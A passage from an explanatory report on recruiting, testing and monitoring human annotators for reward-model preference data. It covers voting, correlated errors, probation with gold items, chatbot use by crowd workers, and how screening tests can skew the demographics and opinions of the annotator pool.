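The firm could have three people label every comparison and take the majority choice, instead of finding better annotators. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time (.7³ + 3 × .7² × .3). Single labels would be only 77% accurate even if a perfect test found the best 20% of applicants.

But the vote costs three times as much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each of its human labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Suppose a firm pays $0.50 per label, tests 200 applicants at $10 each, and hires 40 of them, who each label 5,000 comparisons:

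| | Extra cost | Extra correct labels | Cost per extra correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the top 20% (validity .33) | $2,000 | 4,600 | $0.43 |
| Label everything three times | $200,000 | 16,800 | $11.90 |

Selection is far cheaper than voting, but it can't add as much accuracy. The firm can also do both, and a majority of three selected annotators would be right 81% of the time.

Test scores can make voting more efficient too. If errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is that person's accuracy. An annotator with an accuracy of .90 gets a weight of 2.20, and one with an accuracy of .60 gets .41, so one annotator of the first kind should outvote five of the second. In simulations with ten labelers, the method in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) needed 2.75 labels per example when each person's accuracy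 was known in advance, while the next most efficient method needed 4.78. With less accurate labelers, the gap narrowed to 4.07 versus 5.

This kind of weighting is rare. Klie and colleagues found only three text datasets whose creators reported combining labels with a statistical model, while most of those who combined labels used majority voting. A ten-item test is also too short to set the weights, because the formula would give an infinite weight to someone who got all ten right.

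### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voting works only if annotators make different mistakes. Suppose everyone gets the same 15% of comparisons wrong, perhaps because the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident. On the rest, each person is right 82% of the time and errors are independent, so individual accuracy is still 70%. The result of the vote depends on the number of people:

| Votes per comparison | All errors independent | Everyone wrong on the same 15% |
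|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 81% |
| 9 | 90% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

The two cases look the same until the firm pays for more than three votes and gets less benefit than it expected. Shared errors also raise agreement between two annotators, here from 58% to 75%.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If shared influences make people less accurate but still better than chance, the majority of a large enough group will be right. But if some situations make most people wrong together, no number of votes will recover the right answer. The paper also estimates how many independent people would produce a vote share that varies as much as the group's. For n people whose votes have a correlation of γ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), which can never exceed 1/γ. In the example above, γ is about .41, so by this measure a thousand annotators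 are equivalent to only 2.4 independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows this effect in language models. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Although models with similar training may share more errors than people do, annotators could also share many errors if a firm hires people with similar backgrounds and gives them the same misleading guideline.

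*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI systems, allows for two explanations when judges agree, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias. It updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive.

### What selection is for

If annotators' errors are independent, a firm can fix them by buying more labels, and selection is mainly a way to save money. To fix shared errors, the firm has to change the people, the instructions or the tools. A 2.3-point gain in average accuracy is therefore less valuable than changing which mistakes annotators make.

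Selection doesn't have to remove everyone who makes a shared error. Suppose 70% of applicants always choose the longer answer. When the shorter answer is better, a majority of three will be wrong 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time, so extra votes make the labels worse. If the trial task reduces these people to 30% of those hired, the error rates fall to 22% and 10%. Voting starts to help once they are a minority. The same is roughly true when the firm collects one label per comparison, because the reward model pools information from similar comparisons.

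The firm could test for a bias toward longer answers by including several pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better and scoring them separately. But it has to know about the bias first, and researchers who share the bias will write it into the answer key.

Removing careless annotators is easier than picking out the best ones. If one annotator in ten guesses and the rest are right 70% of the time, overall accuracy is 68%. Rejecting the guessers adds two points, nearly as much as admitting only the top 20% of applicants. A guesser has less than one chance in a thousand of passing the 30-item test. Guessers who always click the first answer do more damage than random ones because their errors all favor that answer.

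Some lapses are too common to screen out. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On four of each person's trials, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. A firm that rejected everyone who missed a swap would have hardly anyone left. Firms should also be cautious about written explanations in trial tasks, because people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made.

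### How reward models respond to errors

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why random errors do limited damage. Suppose careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 points. If the firm reversed 30% of the labels at random, A would win 66% of the time (.9 × .7 + .1 × .3). The gap would fall to about 0.7, but A would still have the higher reward.

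In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested the effect of reversing labels in four public datasets. With 30% of labels reversed, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of that would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As the noise increased, the models' predictions moved toward 50-50 instead of reversing.

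Wu found that a reward model's accuracy can understate the damage from reversed labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy by 0.9 points, but reversing 16% halved its average reward gap. In a larger model, halving the gap took 33%. When half the labels were reversed, using the small model to choose among 64 answers was no better than choosing at random.

Errors on close pairs did much more harm than errors on pairs with large reward gaps. The small model changed its preference on 23% of comparisons when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps, and on 40% when Wu reversed the 30% with the smallest. This experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary mistakes, because people who can't tell two close answers apart will guess right about half the time. Reversing every close pair is more like a bias that all annotators share.

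Reward models may even amplify such a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length and vagueness had an average correlation of +.36 with reward models' preferences but −.12 with people's. It traced the problem partly to the training data, in which these features were more common in preferred answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which larger datasets did not reliably prevent such amplification in other kinds of models.

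### Repeated labels or new comparisons?

A firm that can afford three labels can use them on one comparison or on three different ones. For labels that are right 70% of the time, information theory gives a rough comparison. One bit is enough to settle a comparison completely:

| How the firm uses its labels | Information gained |
|---|---|
| One label | .12 bits |
| Three labels on one comparison, keeping only the majority choice | .25 bits |
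| Three labels on one comparison, keeping every vote | .31 bits |
| Three labels on three comparisons | .36 bits |

New comparisons are better, but only by about 17% if the firm keeps every vote. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that useful new comparisons are cheap to obtain. Language models can produce new answers cheaply, but those answers may be nearly identical to old ones.

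No study in this literature directly compares labeling many examples once with labeling fewer examples repeatedly for reward models trained on human labels, so the evidence comes from related tasks. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, whose experiments used images, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved that labeling many examples once is better, provided that workers' quality is above a certain threshold. A good screen can bring the quality of hired annotators above that threshold, so that the firm no longer needs repeated labels. The paper also showed that a firm can estimate each worker's quality from single labels by comparing them with the predictions of the model it is training.

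*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a few labels predict the views of a whole panel, using three sets of conversations labeled for emotion. The second label on an item was worth 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across more items did better in all 15 comparisons, and significantly so in 14. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) reached the same conclusion for comparing two classifiers, proving that single labels on more examples are the best way to find the more accurate one.

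Researchers disagree about how to use repeated labels. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that training on the majority choice worked better than training on every label for the same examples. The theory in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) favors keeping every label, as long as the model represents uncertainty well enough. Keeping every label seems better suited to reward models, because a two-to-one vote suggests a smaller reward gap than a unanimous one.

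Developers seem to prefer labelling new comparisons to labelling the same ones repeatedly. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels per comparison but kept only one, to imitate typical practice. According to *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers asked for choices between two answers mainly to collect more varied prompts. *HelpSteer2* (2024), by contrast, collected up to five sets of scores for each answer and kept the three that agreed most. This removes careless scores, but it also removes those of a well-informed minority, and it guarantees higher agreement whether or not the remaining scores are right.

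Adding more comparisons doesn't help much if they are poor or irrelevant. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from one dataset could produce a better reward model than 140,000 from another. Doubling a dataset raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7% in the case where it helped most. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas adding checked and filtered ones brought steady gains.

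A firm should probably label most comparisons once and repeat only a sample. The repeats would reveal unclear guidelines and help the firm estimate each annotator's accuracy. Some of them should go to people with a different background or better tools.

The firm should also avoid a pass mark so strict that only a handful of people do all the work. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which studies reward models that adapt to different people, shows mathematically that with a fixed number of annotators, some error remains however many examples each one labels, and only adding annotators can reduce it. A project meant to learn what many different people prefer may therefore do better with 200 fairly accurate annotators than with the 20 highest scorers.

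## From passing a test to months of labeling

The pass-mark calculations in the previous section assume that people work as accurately on the job as they did on the test. But an applicant who wants the job may read every answer twice and look up any fact they doubt. Three weeks later, the same person may be judging their two-hundredth comparison of the day with the television on.

### Maximum and typical performance

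Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, the best work someone can do for a short time, from typical performance, the work they do from day to day. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance* (2008) lists conditions for each from a 1988 study by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli. People show maximum performance when they know they are being evaluated, have been told to do their best, and need to keep it up only briefly. They show typical performance when they work over a long period, aren't aware of being evaluated, and haven't been told to do their best. An admission test measures maximum performance, but a data firm pays mostly for typical performance.

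Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared typical and maximum performance in supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned and the number of entries the cashier canceled per shift, and maximum performance by speed and accuracy in several timed sessions. The two sets of results were at most weakly related. Unreliable records probably don't explain this, at least for speed, because cashiers' scanning rates are very consistent from week to week, as described earlier.

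Later studies found a stronger relationship. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the research and estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at .42. At that level, about 64% of people in the top half on maximum performance would also be in the top half on typical performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation varied with task complexity and with how researchers measured performance.

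Beus and Whitman also found that ability is more closely related to maximum than to typical performance. This makes sense because when everyone is trying hard, most differences in performance come from ability. A firm could therefore overrate its admission test if it checks the test against a short audit that annotators know about. Suppose the test correlates .50 with maximum performance and is related to typical performance only through maximum performance. Given the .42 correlation between maximum and typical performance, the test would correlate .50 × .42, or .21, with typical performance.

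Some selection methods may be better at predicting ordinary work. Klehe and Latham found that interview questions about past behavior and about what applicants would do in an imagined situation both predicted typical performance. The endurance task for summary scorers resembled ordinary work more closely than a ten-item test does, although the workers still knew it was a test.

### Crowd workers whose accuracy hardly changed

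The best evidence that early results last comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which used records of about nine million annotations made on Amazon Mechanical Turk over three to nine months. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other workers' questions and answers were correct.

The researchers counted a description or a question-answer pair as correct if most of the workers who checked it approved it. For the checking work, they measured how often each worker agreed with the majority. They then compared the start and end of the work of everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks:

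| Work | People | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

People who did the checking also became about 25% faster.

Hata and colleagues next tried to predict a person's accuracy in the last tenth of their tasks from their first few. They did this only for the question-writing work, and only for people who had completed at least 200 tasks. Predicting the overall average for everyone gave a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. Using each person's average on the first five tasks cut the error to 3.4 points. Each task required 14 question-answer pairs, so the first five tasks contained 70 pairs and took about 20 minutes.

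The simple average over the first 200 tasks was still off by 3.0 points, so people's accuracy must have changed a little. A curve that allowed for early learning reduced the error to 1.4 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because for people who did only slightly more than 200 tasks, the first 200 included some of the tasks the researchers were trying to predict.

The same researchers ran an experiment to test whether people do only as much as they must. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict standard of 96% or a lenient one of 70%, and showed only some of them their current rating. Workers decided whether short descriptions matched images, and their rating was the share of the last 30 hidden checks they got right. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant effect of either the standard or the visible rating. But the strict standard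 drove people away. Of the 267 workers who had to meet it and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%.

Many of those who left may have been good workers. The strict standard allowed only one mistake in 30 checks, and someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 45% chance of making at least two.

These results are consistent with the cashier study, which compared timed sessions with ordinary shifts. Hata and colleagues compared early paid work with later paid work, and both are closer to typical performance. A data firm can reasonably conclude that an annotator's first paid labels will predict later ones better than an admission test will.

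How much better is uncertain, because the tasks were simple and the workers already had approval ratings of at least 95%. They could stop when tired, which an annotator with a weekly quota may not be able to do. The study tracked accuracy over each person's whole time on the task, so it can't show whether people became careless in the fifth hour of a day. It also left out people who quit early.

Accuracy scores can also fail to show a decline in effort. About 7% of the people who described images, and 2% of those who wrote questions, began repeating phrases that were true of almost any picture. An annotator who has to justify each choice could do the same by writing "more helpful and better organized" every time.

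### Trying people out on the job

A job tryout lets employers observe typical performance before making a permanent commitment. They hire people with little screening, watch their work for six to eight months, and dismiss those who fall below a set standard. Hunter and Hunter's 1984 review put the validity of this method at .44. That figure is not corrected for range restriction, but the correction would probably be small because employers screen out so few applicants. The figure still deserves some caution, since the same review's estimate for work samples later fell from .54 to .33.

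In most jobs, a tryout is expensive. At the $4,000 monthly salary used earlier, a six-month tryout costs $24,000 per person, and weak workers can do a lot of damage in that time. Supervisors also dislike dismissing people, and some avoid it by gradually lowering the standard.

Most of these problems don't arise in annotation. The platform records every label separately, so the firm can start measuring accuracy within the first hour. Weak annotators' labels do no harm if the firm discards them before training the reward model. Contracts are short, and the firm can use a fixed rule to decide whom to keep, where a supervisor might put off the decision. If the firm pays $0.50 per label, a tryout of 125 comparisons costs $62.50, and most of those labels will be usable if the annotator is good.

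The tryout costs annotators more than it costs the firm, since they may have turned down other work to take it. The firm should pay for all of it, including the labels it discards, and tell people in advance how long the tryout will last and what standard they have to meet. Hata and colleagues' results suggest that announcing the standard won't change people's accuracy much, at least on simple tasks.

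### A probation step by step

The firm first prepares a large supply of gold items, so that annotators don't see the same ones repeatedly or share the answers. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 checks for their experiment. During probation, one in five comparisons might be a gold item.

After each gold item, the firm updates its estimate of the annotator's accuracy. The raw percentage is a poor estimate at first, because someone who gets the first five right would score 100%. A better method starts from the accuracy of earlier annotators. If they averaged 80% on gold items with a standard deviation of 10 points, the firm can treat each newcomer as having already answered 15 items and got 12 right. (The number 15 comes from m(1 − m)/s² − 1, where m is the average and s is the standard deviation, both as proportions.) Five correct answers then give an estimate of 17/20, or 85%. The same method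 gives an estimate of 88% for the applicant with a perfect score on ten items, whose vote would otherwise get an infinite weight.

The firm also needs a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose it wants to keep annotators who are right on 90% of gold items and turn away those who are right on 70%. Each annotator starts at 0, gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 4.4 for a mistake. The firm keeps annotators whose score reaches +12 and turns away those whose score falls to −12. A mistake changes the score more than a correct answer because it is stronger evidence of which group an annotator belongs to. The weaker group makes three times as many mistakes as the better group, which gives only 1.3 times as many correct answers as the weaker one.

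Two annotators might progress like this:

| | Gold items answered | Right | Estimated accuracy | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 5 | 5 | 85% | +5.0 | Continue |
| | 12 | 11 | 85% | +6.6 | Continue |
| | 18 | 17 | 88% | +12.6 | Keep |
| Second annotator | 5 | 3 | 75% | −5.8 | Continue |
| | 10 | 6 | 72% | −11.6 | Continue |
| | 11 | 6 | 69% | −16.0 | Stop |

This is a version of the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It makes the wrong decision about either kind of annotator about 5% of the time or less. It needs an average of about 25 gold items for the better kind and 20 for the weaker kind, while a fixed-length test would need about 40 to be as accurate. An annotator whose true accuracy is 80% could pass or fail and will usually take longer, so the firm should set a limit, perhaps 60 gold items, and then decide based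 on the annotator's estimated accuracy.

A person should look at an annotator's mistakes before ending their probation. If several good annotators have missed the same gold item, the answer key is probably wrong.

For annotators who pass, the firm can reduce gold items to about one comparison in 20, close to the share in both Hata's experiment and Palermo's exam data. It can then check each annotator's last 30 gold results for signs of decline, much as exam companies recalibrate their raters. If the firm flags anyone with fewer than 24 correct, then on any one check it has about an 84% chance of flagging an annotator whose accuracy has fallen to 70%, and about a 3% chance of flagging one still at 90%. Over months of checking, even good annotators will probably be flagged at some point, so a flag should lead to a conversation or some retraining rather than dismissal. The check is also slow,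 because 30 gold items at this rate take 600 comparisons.

### Which questions work as checks

A gold item is useful only if annotators treat it like any other comparison. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* tested this in 2025 with 90 annotators from Prolific. Each chose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons, two of which were gold items. Annotators who passed both gold items earned a bonus worth half their basic pay.

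For 45 of the annotators, the checks were realistic gold items. The researchers had used a reward model to find comparisons in which one answer was almost certainly better. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added line saying that this was an attention check and telling them which response to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven comparisons:

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Difference |
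|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic items were 4.1 points better at separating good annotators from weak ones, but this advantage could easily be chance. With only seven comparisons per person, its margin of error is at least 10 points.

There are still good reasons to prefer realistic items. Annotators who can recognize the checks can save their effort for them. Checks with an added instruction also test whether annotators notice the instruction, which is different from testing their judgment. One such check required annotators to choose a reply that explained how to humiliate a former partner on social media, so someone who judged safety perfectly but overlooked the instruction would have failed.

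The researchers draw two rules from their mathematical model of the relationship between a company and an annotator. Gold items should have nearly certain answers, and they should look like the rest of the work. The researchers also recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items. The drawback of the first rule, which exam companies know well, is that items with certain answers can't show how someone handles close ones.

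The model also gives a reason for caution about bonuses. Annotators who know the pass mark may reduce their effort until they are only just above it, where luck still matters. Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 then reduces the variance in who gets the bonus by a factor of only about 2.4, whereas if annotators always worked equally hard, adding checks would very quickly remove doubt about who deserved it. In Hata's experiment, workers with a 70% standard stayed well above it, averaging about 93%, but their task was so easy that doing it badly would have saved them little effort.

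### When a chatbot does the work

Tests and gold items work only if the annotator is the one answering. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts and estimated, from their keystrokes and the text they produced, that 33% to 46% had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30% among workers given no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use a model and making it less convenient cut the share by about half.

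These estimates are old, and far more people use chatbots now. They also come from writing tasks. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, which reduces the temptation to use a chatbot, but it leaves no text for the firm to examine.

AI use can ruin a test that applicants take at home. In the previous section's example, the 30-item test admitted about 15 of the 900 weak applicants and 97 of the 100 strong ones. Suppose 30% of the weak applicants use a chatbot that answers 90% of the items correctly, the same rate as the strong applicants. About 274 weak applicants would then pass, and the share of strong annotators among those admitted would fall from 87% to 26%. A longer test or a higher pass mark wouldn't help, because the chatbot is as accurate as the strong applicants.

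If these people kept using the chatbot at work, their labels might look excellent. In the study of summary scoring, GPT-4 agreed with the experts far better than either group of crowd workers did. But a developer that wants a chatbot's opinion can get it directly for much less money. Annotators who rely on the same chatbot will also share its errors, which voting can't remove. On a project meant to record what people prefer, even sensible labels would be worthless because they would come from the chatbot.

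A supervised test, in a test center or on a video call, gives the firm much better evidence that the score belongs to the applicant. It costs more, so the firm could give it only to applicants who have passed the test at home. If they all answered ten new items live, with a pass mark of 8, about 46 of the 274 weak applicants and 91 of the 97 strong ones would pass again. The share of strong annotators would rise from 26% to 66%. A live session also lets the examiner ask applicants to explain a choice they just made, and to reconsider it when one fact in the answer changes.

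If the project allows AI assistants, the live test should allow them too. Some items should then include a mistake the assistant is known to make, so the firm can see whether the applicant notices it.

A live test still measures maximum performance. It shows that someone can judge answers without help, but not that they will do so at home three weeks later. Ordinary gold items are a weak safeguard against annotators relying on chatbots, especially if the firm uses a reward model to choose the items, because comparisons that are easy for one AI system are probably easy for others. The firm could add items on which experts are certain and common chatbots are usually wrong, perhaps because the answer depends on an unusual rule in the project's guidelines. It would have to test these items regularly against new chatbots and replace those the chatbots had begun to answer correctly.

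## Who is screened out

A pass mark also changes who is in the pool of annotators. Applicants from one demographic group may pass at a much lower rate than those from another. The pass mark can also favor applicants who share the researchers' opinions over equally careful applicants who don't. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Group differences in test scores

Psychologists measure the gap between two groups with the standardized difference, d, the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. When d is .67, about a quarter of the lower-scoring group still score above the other group's average. But when the pass mark is high, a moderate gap in averages produces a large gap in pass rates.

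Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and 20% of the higher-scoring group pass. The pass mark is then .84 standard deviations above that group's average and .84 + .67, or 1.51, above the other group's. Only about 6.5% of the second group score that high, a third of the first group's rate. The table repeats this calculation with average differences between Black and white Americans that Sackett and colleagues list for several selection methods:

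| Selection method | d | Pass rate in the lower-scoring group when 20% of the other group pass | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMA tests | .79 | 5.1% | .26 |
| Work sample tests | .67 | 6.5% | .33 |
| Job knowledge tests | .54 | 8.4% | .42 |
| Biographical data, empirically keyed | .33 | 12.1% | .60 |
| Structured interviews | .23 | 14.2% | .71 |
| Integrity tests | .10 | 17.3% | .87 |

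These are averages over many ordinary jobs, and none of them comes from annotators. Some are based on job applicants and others on current employees or mixed groups. The figure for job knowledge tests comes only from current employees, who have already passed a selection process, so the gap among applicants may be larger. A firm also can't use these figures to predict the gaps it will see when recruiting in Kenya or the Philippines, where the relevant groups are different.

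In the United States, pass rates are usually compared using the four-fifths rule from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, generally treats a ratio below .80 between a group's pass rate and the highest group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Of the methods in the table, only integrity tests would meet that standard with a 20% pass rate.

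The rule is only a rough guide. If five of 20 applicants from one group pass and three of 20 from another, the ratio of their pass rates is .60, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people. The guidelines allow for this, and they also allow the agency to treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

A lower pass mark reduces the disparity. With a d of .67, the ratio of the two groups' pass rates is .50 when half of the higher-scoring group pass, and it reaches .80 only when about 90% do. The instruction backtranslation project accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants. If it had accepted 2.9% of the higher-scoring group, it would have accepted about 0.5% of the lower-scoring group. This is another reason to use a trial task mainly to reject guessers.

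An unreliable test can look fairer than it is. Random error widens the spread of scores within each group without moving the averages, so d shrinks. If two groups' true scores differ by .80 standard deviations, the observed d will be about .51 on a test with a reliability of .40, and .65 on a test three times as long. The shorter test has less adverse impact at the same pass rate, but only because luck plays a larger part in who passes.

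### The trade-off between validity and diversity

Employers long believed they had to give up a lot of validity to hire a more diverse group, because GMA tests seemed to predict performance best and also showed the largest score differences between groups. Some employers gave the GMA test less weight than its validity seemed to justify. Others set a very low pass mark, which removed most of the test's benefit.

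The revised validities make this dilemma less severe. When Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for six selection methods, the weight for GMA fell from .40 with the old estimates to .23 with the new ones, below the weights for structured interviews, integrity tests and biographical data. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* concluded that GMA tests aren't the main cause of the trade-off, and that researchers should focus on the other methods. Critics who favor the larger GMA estimates would expect a greater loss of validity from dropping the test. Even with the revised figures, an employer has to give up some validity to reach a ratio of .80, though less than psychologists used to think.

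For a data firm, the difficult choice is more likely to be about the trial task. Suppose a firm uses a structured interview with a validity of .42 and a d of .23, and considers adding a trial task with a validity of .33 and a d of .67. If scores on the two correlate .30 and the firm weights them equally, the results are:

| | Validity | d | Ratio when 20% of the higher-scoring group pass |
|---|---|---|---|
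| Interview alone | .42 | .23 | .71 |
| Interview and trial task | .47 | .56 | .40 |

The combined d for the interview and trial task is (.67 + .23)/√(2 × 1.30), and the combined validity follows the same formula with the two validities in the numerator. Adding the trial task to the interview raises validity by .05 but more than doubles the group difference. A firm that knows this might still want the task, because a work sample can reveal errors that an interview can't. The .23 may not apply to an AI interviewer, because it comes from older research on interviews, and software that scores answers could make different mistakes.

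*On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration* objects that such calculations judge applicants one at a time and so leave out the benefits of a diverse group. It argues that these benefits matter most when people depend on each other's work. Annotators rarely work together, but a developer pools their labels, and pooling works better when people make different mistakes, so the argument applies here to some extent. However, demographic variety doesn't guarantee different errors. Two people from different countries may both prefer the longer answer, so a firm that wants different errors should measure them directly.

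### How a test can select for opinions

A test can also narrow the range of opinions in the pool, even if every demographic group passes at the same rate.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a short story and asks for comments. One reply points out the flaws directly, and the other starts with praise. Of 1,000 applicants, half prefer blunt replies to such requests and half prefer gentle ones. The researchers who write the answer key prefer blunt ones. Their test has ten items with a right answer and ten like this one, and the pass mark is 15 out of 20.

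All the applicants are equally careful and get 90% of the items with a right answer. On the other ten, those who like blunt replies match the researchers 80% of the time, and those who like gentle replies match them 40% of the time:

| | Prefer blunt replies | Prefer gentle replies |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Pass rate on the full test | 93% | 20% |
| Number admitted | 467 | 102 |
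| Pass rate if only the ten items with a right answer count and the pass mark is 8 | 93% | 93% |

Half of the applicants liked blunt replies, but 82% of those the firm admitted do. On new comparisons of this kind, the whole applicant pool would have chosen the blunt reply 60% of the time, while the people admitted choose it 73% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the blunt reply's lead in the reward model's scores grows from 0.4 points to 1.0. Nobody made a mistake, and the labels will look better than before because the annotators agree more often.

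Screening can also reject people over real differences of opinion. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked people with different political views to rate how toxic social media posts were. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. An answer key based on one group's ratings would tend to reject people who rated the posts as the other group did.

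Preferences about chatbots also vary across and within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. This points to a limit on what hiring can achieve. If every response shown to annotators is polite and cautious, an annotator who would have liked something different cannot record that preference, however diverse the pool of annotators is.

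Screening may have only a small effect on everyday requests, since the InstructGPT annotators seem to have shared many preferences. But OpenAI chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers, so applicants in general may have differed more.

A screen can select for opinions even when it doesn't check annotators' answers against a key. For example, when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, they also removed many lenient judgments of harm.

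### Facts, rules and values

A firm can avoid much of this by sorting its test items before it scores them:

| Kind of item | Example | What settles it | How to use it for admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item with a right answer | Which reply gives the correct past tense of "teach"? | A fact that anyone can check | Score it |
| Policy item | Which reply is better if the user asked for one sentence and the rule puts instructions first? | The developer's written rule | Score it after showing the rule |
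| Value item | Should a comment on a short story start with praise? | Nothing, unless the developer adopts a rule | Don't score it, or use it only to describe the pool |

Some items involve both facts and values. Whether a drug can damage the liver is a question of fact, but whether a chatbot should mention a one-in-100,000 risk to an anxious user depends partly on values. One way to find such items is to have several people who know the subject and have read the guidelines judge the same items. If they still disagree about an item after comparing reasons and checking the facts, the firm should treat it as a value item or write a rule for it.

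The example test for Katya's project needs the same check. On difficult pairs, applicants earned credit according to how many experienced annotators had made the same choice. This scoring is reasonable when the annotators disagree because an error is hard to spot. But if they disagree because some prefer a warmer tone, it favors whichever taste was more common among people the firm had already hired.

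The firm can still use value items without scoring them, by comparing the choices of all applicants with those of the people it admits. In the example above, 60% of choices would favor blunt replies before selection and 73% after it, a shift that agreement rates alone would not reveal. The firm could then correct for the shift by giving about 4.6 times as much weight to each label from people who prefer gentle replies. However, the corrected results would depend heavily on the 102 people in that group, so it is better not to reject the other applicants who prefer gentle replies.

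### When a developer wants one policy

Many developers want a chatbot to treat similar requests alike, and don't want annotators to vote on how it should behave. They may also have good reasons to reject some common opinions. A developer that has decided not to count racist beliefs as a legitimate difference of taste has no duty to average them into its toxicity labels. Exam boards work in a similar way, since a student's grade shouldn't depend on whether the rater personally values spelling.

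This argument is convincing when the policy is written down. According to Chalkidis, developers all describe their aims as some form of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely specify which comes first when these conflict. It is also often unclear who chose the aims. Without a written priority, an applicant who "fails" a question where honesty and kindness conflict has differed from a researcher in taste rather than broken a rule.

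Annotators also don't need to agree with a policy to apply it consistently. In the policy-dependent pairs described earlier, applicants apply a rule and later its opposite, so those who pass have followed at least one rule they would not have chosen. Annotators who dislike a rule may follow it less carefully over several months, but the firm can check for that with gold items. Testing directly whether applicants can follow rules also leaves the firm with annotators who can notice when a rule produces a bad result.

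A project meant to learn what the public wants needs a different kind of screen. It should check that people are paying attention, understand the language and are answering the questions themselves. It should then recruit a suitable range of people without screening them by their preferences.

### Unpaid tests

Applicants who can't afford to work for free may drop out before anyone scores their answers. If 1,000 people each spend half an hour on an unpaid test and 30 are hired, they give the firm 500 hours, or nearly 17 for every person hired. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the Communications Workers of America survey, paying all of them would cost $7,500 ($250 per hire), or 1.5% of a $500,000 contract.

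Requiring a long work history can burden workers even more. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), Jonathan Kummerfeld studied the common rule that crowd workers must complete a certain number of tasks before they can take better-paid ones. Using workers' online discussions and published advice to researchers, Kummerfeld estimated that newcomers spend about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid work to qualify. Tests on two language tasks suggested that researchers could relax the requirement and still get good data.

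The studies that compared selection methods leave out this cost. The *CrowdCog* researchers spent nothing extra to screen on work history because workers had already borne the expense of building it. A short paid test shifts that expense to the firm, which chose the standard and benefits from it. The firm should certainly pay applicants if it uses their test answers as training data, because those answers are then ordinary work.

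### US law in late 2026

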